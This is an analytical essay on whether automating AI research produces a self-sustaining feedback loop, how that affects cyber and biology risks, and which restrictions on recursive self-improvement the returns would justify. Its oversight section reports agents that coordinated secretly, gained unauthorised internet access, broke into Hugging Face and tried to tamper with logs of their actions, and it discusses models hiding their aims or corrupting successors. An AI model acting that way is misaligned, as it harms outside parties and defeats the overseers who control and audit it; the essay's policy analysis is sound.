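If r is 0.3, roughly the value for the American economy, AI research looks ordinary. The loop prolongs the boost by about four months, and battery design with an r of 0.83 and no loop would improve more in the first year than AI research would. If r for AI research is 0.83, close to the estimate for computer chess, the loop makes a very large difference even though it fades.

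The 33 doublings amount to a ten-billion-fold improvement, which may be more than software allows. The low end of Forethought's estimate of the remaining room for improvement is a million-fold, or about 20 doublings. Returns would also worsen as software improved, so the boost would probably be shorter than the table suggests.

### If research effort keeps growing

The example also assumes that research effort stops growing once AI takes over, apart from what the loop adds. Before automation, with these values of λ and β, effort had to grow 2.3-fold each year to sustain a doubling every 12 months. Without that growth, ten doublings take battery design 15 years even after a hundredfold boost, compared with ten years at the old pace.

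If effort in battery design kept growing at the old rate, ten doublings would take a little under five years. Growth would then return to its old rate, with batteries about five and a half years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. This is the one-off boost the sceptic has in mind.

In AI research, the loop has a lasting effect if the compute that runs AI researchers keeps growing. Each doubling of that compute then leads to r/(1 − r) doublings of software in the long run, compared with r doublings without the loop. That is about five doublings instead of 0.83 when r is 0.83, one instead of 0.5 when r is 0.5, and 0.43 instead of 0.3 when r is 0.3. This growth depends on new chips, so it isn't self-sustaining, but it isn't a one-off boost either. The sceptic's description fits AI research only if hardware stops growing or r is low.

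Growth in hardware also supports the sceptic's case, because it can increase research effort in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a ten-year scenario in which research effort by AI grows at least 12-fold a year with no software feedback loop. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.5 a year, better algorithms a factor of two, and more compute for running models another 2.5. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

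With a software feedback loop, the same forecast rises to about 40-fold a year. Over the decade, AI research effort would grow by a factor of 10^16 with the loop and 10^11 without it, so 11 of the 16 factors of ten don't depend on the loop. These forecasts assume that more AI labour, or more efficient AI labour, does proportionately more research, which may not hold over so many factors of ten.

### How scarce compute shortens the boost

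A hundred times as many AI researchers may not provide a hundred times as much research effort, because they also need compute for experiments. Suppose experimental compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's budget, and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is one. If experimental compute stays fixed, a hundred times as much labour provides only 4.6 times as much research effort, and progress is at first 2.2 times as fast instead of ten times.

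To keep the comparison fair, suppose that battery design depends just as heavily on a fixed stock of test equipment. With r at 0.83, the results are then:

| | Boost lasts | First-year improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Battery design | 1.8 doublings | 2.9-fold |
| AI research, if better software allows no extra experiments | 2.6 doublings | 3.2-fold |
| AI research, if experiments become cheaper as fast as AI labour | 11 doublings | 4.0-fold |

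The first-year improvement in AI software falls from 190-fold to between 3.2-fold and 4.0-fold, which is not much more than the improvement in battery design. The sceptic can therefore be right about the first year even if r, measured without compute, is close to one. Over a longer period, whether research gains differ from other gains depends on how much cheaper experiments become. If they become cheaper as fast as AI labour does, the boost to AI software still lasts for six times as many doublings as the boost to battery design.

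If compute and labour are complements, extra labour also runs into the ceiling discussed earlier. Near that ceiling, additional AI researchers contribute almost nothing, so progress slows just as it would without a feedback loop, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

### Growth spurts

The growth spurts mentioned earlier, in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that a system needs, also end in a slowdown. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, training involves two processes whose compute costs add up:

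1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI improves only the second. If each process initially uses half the compute, making the second ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises it 1.98-fold. The total gain cannot exceed twofold, however efficient the second process becomes.

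The second process matters less and less because it uses a shrinking share of the compute. At the start, a 1 per cent gain in its efficiency raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold improvement, the same gain adds only 0.09 per cent. Progress stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first process, however good it has become at improving the second.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that runs calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by many factors of ten and may still improve a lot more.

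Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, apply similar reasoning to research ideas. People can reach every apple on the tree, while AI agents can reach only the low ones but pick them more cheaply. Let h be the share of possible improvements that agents can find, and let u and v measure how much searching people and agents have done. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

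h × e^(−u−v) + (1 − h) × e^(−u)

More searching by agents shrinks only the first term. Suppose agents can find half of the improvements, at a tenth of what people cost. A company then gets the most from its budget by running agents until they have found eight ninths of the improvements within their reach, and then paying people to continue. After that, a given amount of human work reduces what is left by the same percentage as before, so AI has advanced the technology once without changing how fast people improve it.

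This model differs from Jones's equation, in which more AI researchers always add something. As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty judged that agents could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the same agent again would not produce a second week or month of progress, because it had already found most of what it could.

Their evidence comes partly from a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Over 77 records since May 2024, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming techniques and saved about 1 per cent each. In another test, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small model's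 training code over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Most of the changes that helped adjusted existing settings.

This evidence dates from early 2026, and agents can probably do better now. Cunningham and Shetty expected pretraining to be one of the harder parts for agents to improve, because testing a change takes so long. The recent faster improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss would count against that expectation if AI caused it.

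Their model also allows for many boosts in a row, since each new generation of agents can make improvements that the last could not. Total progress could look smooth, because companies release AI models often and each human discovery gives agents something new to improve. The loop sustains itself if, each time the length of task that agents can complete doubles, those agents more than double it again for the next generation. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond what today's agents can make. The end of one boost is therefore only weak evidence that the whole loop is fading.

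### Just below and just above one

In Jones's equation, near-term progress changes only gradually as r rises past one. Suppose again that λ is 0.5, that software used to double every 12 months, and that full automation makes progress ten times as fast at first. In the following year, software doubles 9.2 times if r is 0.95, ten times if r is one, and 10.9 times if r is 1.05. Only the last case leads to a singularity, about six years after full automation. Software would reach any ceiling in Forethought's range well before then.

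These small differences are within the margin of error of the estimates of r. In Tadepalli's simulations, for example, the lower of the two returns has a median of 0.99, which Tadepalli considers no different in practice from the central estimate of 1.07. With r at 0.99, a hundredfold boost would take more than 650 doublings to wear off, far more than software could ever undergo. The loop would therefore end when software reached its limits, as it would with r slightly above one.

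An acceleration with an r above one also ends eventually, but a great deal can change before it does. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

The sceptic's case is therefore strongest when r is about 0.5 or lower, or when scarce compute and hard-to-automate algorithms stop research effort from growing as software improves. In those cases, a gain in AI research ability affects AI research in much the same way as a similar gain in another field affects that field. If r is between about 0.7 and one and better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, the boost lasts for at least three times as many doublings as it would without the feedback loop.

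Whether r is above or below one determines the kind of long-run growth, but progress in the first year depends far more on the initial speed-up than on whether r is 0.95 or 1.05. If r is exactly one, software doubles ten times in the first year if automation makes progress ten times as fast, but only about twice if scarce compute limits the speed-up to 2.2-fold.

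## Would faster AI research make AI more dangerous in other fields?

A boom in AI research changes how fast software improves, whether the boom accelerates or fades. The danger also depends on what the improved systems can do, who controls them and how good the defences are. Even explosive progress would be harmless if only chess programs improved. Systems can also become dangerous after years of steady progress. The case for singling out research ability therefore depends on its fourth premise, that faster progress extends to dangerous abilities.

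### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide abilities into narrow and broad, with only the narrow ones feeding back into AI research. A model that gets better at writing and testing training code speeds up the search for better algorithms even if it gets no better at biology.

Progress in biology depends on how fast algorithms improve and on how much each improvement adds to a model's ability in biology. Call the second quantity the pass-through: the percentage by which the ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the pass-through stays constant, biology accelerates whenever algorithms do. If it shrinks as algorithms improve, progress in biology can slow down while algorithms improve ever faster. In the notation used so far, a broad ability accelerates if

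sλ − β + q > 0

The first two terms together are positive when algorithmic progress accelerates. The last term, q, is the percentage change in the pass-through when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, so it is negative if the pass-through shrinks.

In mathematics and coding, q may be close to zero. Chan and colleagues explain that models in these fields learn by attempting problems and checking whether the attempts succeed, which requires little except compute. In biology, models may have to learn from slower, noisier or more expensive experiments. Better training algorithms don't make cells grow faster, so a shortage of experimental results could make further improvements in algorithms less and less useful.

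With Chan and colleagues' values, sλ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes algorithmic progress 1.31 times as fast. Progress in biology then accelerates too, unless its pass-through falls by more than 24 per cent with each doubling. A weaker acceleration is more likely to stay confined to AI research. If r is 1.2, s is 1 and λ is 0.6, a fall of just under 7 per cent per doubling is enough to stop biology from accelerating.

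Even then, progress in biology could be much faster than today. Suppose full automation makes algorithmic progress eight times as fast (the middle of Forethought's range), sλ − β is again 0.39, and the pass-through falls by 30 per cent with each doubling. Progress in biology then starts at eight times its old pace, slows by about 8 per cent with each doubling, and returns to its old pace after 24 doublings.

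### How far recent gains have spread

Cunningham and colleagues guess that q is close to zero for AI abilities in general. Over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in training compute has added about the same number of points to models' ECI scores. But the ECI combines many benchmarks, so it can hide a field that is falling behind. The guess also assumes that better algorithms help as much as extra compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results call into question.

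Tests of scientific knowledge give some direct evidence of spillover. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Eighteen months later, the best reasoning models outscored PhD-level experts. One of them, DeepSeek's R1, reportedly used about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, so a larger training run can't explain its gain. Chan and colleagues cite R1 as an example of a model that learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. This suggests that methods used to improve mathematics and coding also improve reasoning about science, though exam answers are much easier to check than experimental designs.

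The evidence is stronger for cyber ability, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, thinks this skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. AISI also tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. METR's time horizon, which is measured mostly on software tasks, has doubled about every 4.3 months.

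But cyber is also where one would most expect spillover, since the work is mostly programming and a break-in either works or fails. Even within cyber, gains have been uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges but only from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

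None of these tests involves laboratory work, so they are stronger evidence of wide spillover within digital fields than of spillover into experimental biology. Spillover into biology could increase if AI researchers found algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. These would ease the shortage of data that holds biology back, and q could even become positive for a while. Cunningham and colleagues mention such a discovery as one way narrow progress could quickly become broad, but they also think AI agents may be worse at finding major breakthroughs like this than at making measurable improvements to existing algorithms.

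### Defences that can't keep up

Chan and colleagues describe three harms that an intelligence explosion could bring: threats that outpace defences, weaker human oversight and weaker checks on power. None of these depends entirely on r being above one.

AI can speed up threats more than the defences against them. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Institutions add further delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American regulators, who held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because a rule requires 15 days' public notice.

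Suppose a defence takes a year to build and a new threat appears every two years, so defenders can usually keep up. If threats appear eight times as often, four arrive while one defence is being built. A temporary boost to AI research could cause this, whatever the value of r. If r is below one, new threats eventually become less frequent and defenders may catch up, provided nothing irreversible has happened. Ord adds that larger jumps between model releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

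The boost may not require a software feedback loop. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, which has no such loop, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human research effort. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of technological progress at the current rate. They expect slow experiments and scarce equipment to reduce that figure, but still think a century's worth in a decade is likely. At that pace, ten times the current one, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

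Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both attack and defence there. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But finding flaws faster helps only organisations that install the fixes. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

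### Oversight as people leave the research

Automating AI research would weaken oversight even if progress stayed at its present pace. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them.

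An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows that AI agents can cause harm without an intelligence explosion. The company had set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Agents that do research inside a company could cause worse harm, because they could also corrupt the models they help build.

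Faster progress makes the problem worse, because if the same staff have to review eight times as many changes, each change gets an eighth of the attention. AI could do some of the reviewing, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how to use AI reliably for oversight, and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

### Checks on power

Faster research could also turn a small technical lead into a large one. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a leading company is four months ahead of a rival, and automation makes the leader's progress eight times as fast while the rival's pace stays the same. After four months, the rival would be behind by 32 months of progress at the old pace.

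If the boost is temporary and the rival gets the same boost four months later, the gap closes as the leader slows down. If r is above one, the leader's progress keeps speeding up and the gap keeps growing until software approaches its limits. So a lasting technical gap between otherwise similar companies depends on r more than the other two harms do.

A temporary gap could still have permanent effects. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. Cunningham and colleagues warn that elites could use a brief gain in power to capture institutions. Some of the danger doesn't depend on a gap in speed. If AI takes over key government functions, anyone who wants to seize power needs fewer people to cooperate, even if AI research has stopped.

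Technology also spreads, which could help preserve checks on power. Chan and colleagues add that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could make relations between states more stable. A gap of 32 months' worth of progress would be less worrying if the progress were mainly in protecting networks rather than attacking them.

### Could the same speed make AI safer?

AI can speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. If it sped up both equally, and companies waited for safety results before each new step, a faster pace would add much less risk. But Ord expects AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, companies' deliberations or society's understanding.

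The division between narrow and broad abilities gives one reason for this. AI can make fast progress on safety problems with a clear score. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, Claude agents beat human researchers on such a problem, but their result did not carry over cleanly to larger models. Other problems, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its aims, have no reliable score, so progress on them may depend on slower human judgement. Faster research on the first kind would be of limited help if safety also required solving the second.

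Chan and colleagues give two further reasons why the harms might be smaller than they fear. AI could surpass people in narrow fields such as cyber and mathematics long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because scientists would still need to run experiments and companies to build supply chains. Both reasons are more reassuring about biology and weapons than about cyber, where an AI can do harm as soon as it has the skill.

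### Abilities that are dangerous without a loop

Recent tests of cyber ability show how dangerous a model can be without improving itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every run they completed.

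| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its simulated networks before. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. One way a model can reach that threshold, as OpenAI defines it, is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

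The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show how often the public versions would succeed against a real company. The change from no successes to a perfect record also makes progress look more sudden than it was, because a test that counts only complete break-ins ignores partial progress. Irregular's results for the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, show a large but less abrupt improvement.

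Even so, the danger doesn't depend on a feedback loop. Someone with access to such a model and no safeguards could run many copies at once, and a thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $170,000. Less capable systems already do harm. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use cheap, widely available models, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

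Slow experiments may limit how quickly AI improves at biology, but a model that helped someone misuse existing knowledge could be dangerous even if no better model ever followed, because a virus spreads without further help. Chan and colleagues worry that models could become capable in biology before safeguards against misuse are good enough. The danger is also harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity, because AISI can simulate a whole cyberattack on a computer, while much of the work in biology happens in a laboratory.

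### What "uniquely dangerous" can still mean

AI research ability is therefore not unique in how much direct harm it can do. If cyber ability stopped improving today, current models would remain a threat, but defenders would have time to prepare. Faster AI research, however, could bring forward dangerous abilities in many fields at once, including some nobody has built a test for. Automating the research also removes people from work where they might notice the danger. No other ability discussed here has both effects to the same degree.

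The strength of this claim depends on the pass-through, so the evidence supports it better for cyber than for biology. Larger training runs also raise many abilities at once, so research ability is not unique in this respect. If AISI is right that cyber skill comes from general gains in autonomy and programming, it is hard to separate from research ability, because those gains also make a model a better AI researcher. A developer who trains a model to be better at AI research may therefore also make it a better hacker, before any feedback loop has begun.

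## Do the returns justify a restriction aimed at research ability?

In 2026, several politicians and organisations proposed restrictions on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Most of them fear that people will lose control of AI, and they hardly mention the returns to research. Whether the returns justify a restriction is therefore a separate question from whether its supporters have good reasons for it.

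### What the proposals would restrict

In September, Brakel (2026) asked governments to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, argued in *We must pressure AI companies* that AI incidents are getting worse and that companies can't police themselves.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter proposal in the US Congress that month. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The stated aim is to stop companies from "building machines humans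 cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

The Act would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Hacking ability is another, so the Act does not single out research ability, but Casar's later idea does. In November, the day after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, Casar posted "Ban RSI". He then called a "skinny bill" against RSI a priority for the next Congress. METR's estimate doesn't show that r is above one, though, because a one-off gain could also double the pace.

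Representative Ro Khanna plans a similar ban. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would cover models that improve themselves or change their own goals or shutdown controls, and would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the British political leader Andy Burnham also called for urgent international agreement on RSI, which could remove people from the loop.

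The Institute for Security and Technology has not settled on a restriction. It expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to build up through many small improvements to models and the tools around them, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson, its research director for AI security, discusses how to tell routine AI development from true RSI in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

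Only Chan and colleagues use estimates of r, and they propose milder measures. They want companies to report how much of their research they have automated, governments to develop ways to pace it, and society to prepare for the consequences.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Main reason | Uses an estimate of r? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Companies' use of RSI, until it is safe | Worsening incidents, and companies that can't police themselves | No |
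| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and systems with any of six traits | Machines that people can't control | No |
| Casar's narrower ban | RSI, until there is better control | Loss of control | No |
| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improving models, until an agency approves | Risk of human extinction | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Still to be decided through risk thresholds | Loss of meaningful control | No |
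| Chan and colleagues | The pace of automated research | Progress too fast for society, weaker oversight and weaker checks on power | Yes |

None of the political proposals depends on an estimate of r, so a low one would not refute them. A high estimate would justify them only if restricting research ability also prevented something that limits on other abilities would not.

### Four cases

Suppose regulators allow full automation but review AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and each review takes three months. The table shows how many times software doubles during each of the first three reviews if development continues. As in the earlier example, λ is 0.5, software doubled every 12 months before automation, and automation makes progress ten times as fast at first. At the old pace, software would double 0.25 times during a review.

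| Case | r | First review | Second review | Third review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above one | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Near one | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Below one, with a large boost | 0.83 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Well below one | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With r at 1.4, each review is further out of date than the last by the time it ends. Software is about 120 times better after six months and 13,000 times better after nine. Limits on other abilities work only if regulators know which abilities to test and finish testing before the next system arrives. A restriction on research ability would slow every dangerous ability that depends on better software, including those nobody has a test for. But a restriction would also give up the most progress in this case, because a thousandfold improvement would take ten years at the old pace instead of less than eight months. Chan and colleagues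 think an explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. A permanent ban would give up that speedup, while a one-year pause would delay the benefits by about a year.

When r is one, reviews don't fall further behind each time, but software still improves almost sixfold during each one. The danger comes from the jump in speed when research is automated, and a limit on pace would address that about as well as a ban. If a rule held the speed-up to twofold, software would improve only about 1.4-fold during a review. AI would still improve at twice the old rate, so society would lose less than under a ban.

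When r is 0.83, the first year looks much the same as in the first two cases, although in theory this case is a fizzle. After about two years, however, software doubles less than once per review, so regulators who wait will eventually catch up, unlike in the other cases. A restriction on research ability would therefore be useful mainly during those two years. The burst of progress would still come once the restriction was lifted, so the delay helps only if people use the time to improve defences, tests and oversight.

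If r is 0.3, the burst is mostly over after two reviews. Automation adds about 21 months of progress in total, which makes AI roughly three times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Limits on hacking or biology could keep up with that, and they would also apply to models that became dangerous through larger training runs. Apart from the loss of human oversight, a ban on research ability would prevent little that these limits miss. The ban would also deprive society of cheaper AI and faster safety research.

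These cases depend on the initial speed-up as much as on r. If scarce compute limited the speed-up to 2.2-fold while r stayed at 1.4, software would double fewer than two times over the first three reviews. That is less than in the last case, where r is only 0.3 but the speed-up is tenfold. A regulator worried about the first year should therefore want to know how large the initial speed-up will be, even if nobody can yet say whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

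### Is an even chance enough?

Nobody knows which case is real. Forethought puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 per cent, and progress accelerates in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though that figure is not a probability. One argument for restriction is that a 50 per cent chance of runaway progress is far too high, because its worst effects could be permanent.

A simple expected-value test shows how much this argument needs. Let p be the chance of runaway progress, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and B the benefits the restriction would cost. The restriction is worthwhile if

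p × e × H > B

If p and e are both a half, H has to be more than four times B, and if p is only a quarter, more than eight times. Chan and colleagues include human extinction among the possible outcomes, and for someone who gives that serious weight, H is easily more than eight times B. Someone who expects mostly manageable problems would reject a ban even if runaway progress were certain. A better estimate of r might change p by a factor of two or three, but opinions about H differ by much more, so most of the disagreement would remain.

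The test also leaves out any harm from a large but temporary boost, and it treats B as fixed, although runaway progress would bring benefits as well as harms sooner. And e could be small if other countries carried on, which is why Brakel wants investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China.

One objection is that models this uncertain can't justify a ban. Estimates of r fall on both sides of one, and a law that threatens 20 years in prison needs stronger evidence. The argument from an even chance is also too broad, because it applies even more strongly to AI chip design, which probably has the stronger feedback loop.

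This reply is strong against a permanent ban and weaker against a temporary one. Governments can lift a pause once the evidence improves, but they may be unable to reverse the effects of an explosion. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, makes a similar distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He accepts that the world may need a pause, possibly for several years, and wants an AI agency, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. However, a pause "until it is safe" can last indefinitely if nobody has defined what would count as safe.

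The wording of a ban matters as much as its length. Reason notes that Sanders and Casar describe today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so on their own description the Act would outlaw systems that companies already use. It is unclear whether doubling the pace of research, as METR found at Anthropic, would count as "greatly" accelerating it. Neither "automate" nor "greatly" refers to the feedback loop. An AI could automate most research while r was 0.3, and the ban would treat it like one that was about to set off an explosion.

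Some policies are worth having whatever r turns out to be. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, considers cases in which automation makes algorithmic efficiency improve ten times as fast, twice as fast or only 20 per cent faster. It concludes that automated research merits targeted policy in every case, and favours a measure that would reveal more of what happens inside AI companies. Outsiders may otherwise miss an acceleration, since AI already improves too fast for most people to follow.

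### Could a measured loop trigger the restriction?

A middle course would be to write the restriction now but apply it only if measurements show that the loop has become dangerous. The natural quantity to measure is the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, which is above 1 when progress sustains its own acceleration. Their rough calibration gave 0.56, which would already have set off a trigger at 0.5 but not one at 1.

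It is hard to measure the product precisely enough while companies keep adding staff and chips. In the table above, the first three cases differ by only 0.6 doublings in the first review, well within the error of current measurements. They are easy to tell apart by the third review, but with r at 1.4, software is about 120 times better before that review begins. A trigger that waits for clear evidence of an r above one could therefore come too late in the case where it matters most.

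A trigger based on speed would react sooner. Ord suggests enforced pauses at certain AI capability levels and limits on monthly gains. Suppose a rule took effect whenever software doubled more than once in three months. All four cases would trigger it during the first review, and only the case with r at 0.3 would drop below the limit during the second. But a rule that slows research also lowers the measured pace, so a low pace would not be evidence that the rule could safely be lifted. Lifting it would have to depend on something else, such as the reliable monitoring of automated research that Chan and colleagues propose as a condition for continued development.

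Either kind of trigger depends on data that companies have reasons to withhold or present favourably. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. They suggest that governments could require outside evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. Data centre operators could also prepare to pause particular research workloads without shutting everything down.

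Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use these powers to slow every company except one it favours. They also accept that nobody has yet precisely defined the start of an intelligence explosion. For now, the case for reporting is therefore stronger than the case for any particular numerical trigger, because setting the number requires the data that reporting would provide.

### What if the loop still needs human judgement?

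Salvaggio, who writes about technology and society, doubts that today's evidence shows a self-improvement loop that could run by itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rests on benchmarks, and that computers can check most benchmark answers. Companies train models for this kind of task. The gains are real, but they don't show that AI has improved at the parts of research that computers can't check.

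Salvaggio also questions the "self" in self-improvement. Every improvement loop replaces human judgement with some signal, such as a test score, and someone has to choose that signal and notice when it stops being useful. Agents that are copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to a microphone picking up its own speaker until the echoes turn into noise.

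In an experiment from summer 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies without seeing the papers, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the technical set-up but did badly at the rest of the work. They used feedback poorly and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

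This is good evidence against treating faster results on well-specified tasks as the start of an explosion, and METR limited its estimate to such tasks. It fits the growth spurts described earlier, in which AI improves everything it can measure and then stalls. The microphone comparison is less convincing, since each training run in AI research brings in new information from outside the model. The experiment also tested only one generation of agents, and Anthropic's models have been getting better at choosing the next research step. Salvaggio's evidence is therefore stronger on whether the loop was incomplete in mid-2026 than on how long it will stay incomplete.

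If Salvaggio is right, a ban on RSI based on fear of an intelligence explosion is premature. But his argument also supports oversight. A loop that optimizes for a poor substitute for human judgement can produce systems that score well but behave badly, and this can continue for longer when fewer people check that substitute.

### Grounds that need no growth model

Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, describes RSI as dangerous not in itself but when people lack control over the process and AI agents act against their wishes. Brakel, Casar and Khanna give a similar reason. It doesn't depend on r, because an AI could secretly corrupt even a single successor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any acceleration, and an AI company that could no longer explain how its newest model came about would have a problem even if the next one took five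 years to build.

These grounds support a rule about how AI systems are used rather than a ban on research ability. Training a model to write and test code well also makes it better at AI research, so a rule about ability would cover much ordinary software work. A rule about use could let companies train such models but require human approval before an AI system changes the training, monitoring or security of its successor. Chan and colleagues also suggest running some automated research on computers cut off from outside networks, so that agents can't escape or steal the finished model. Ord lists keeping meaningful human control among the possible restrictions.

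Such rules would slow research somewhat, most of all where AI produces work faster than people can check it. Because human approval would be a fixed step, the rules would also limit how much automation could speed up the loop, even though their purpose is control. A company would face this slowdown whether r was 0.3 or 1.4, but it could still use AI to write code, run experiments and look for safety problems.
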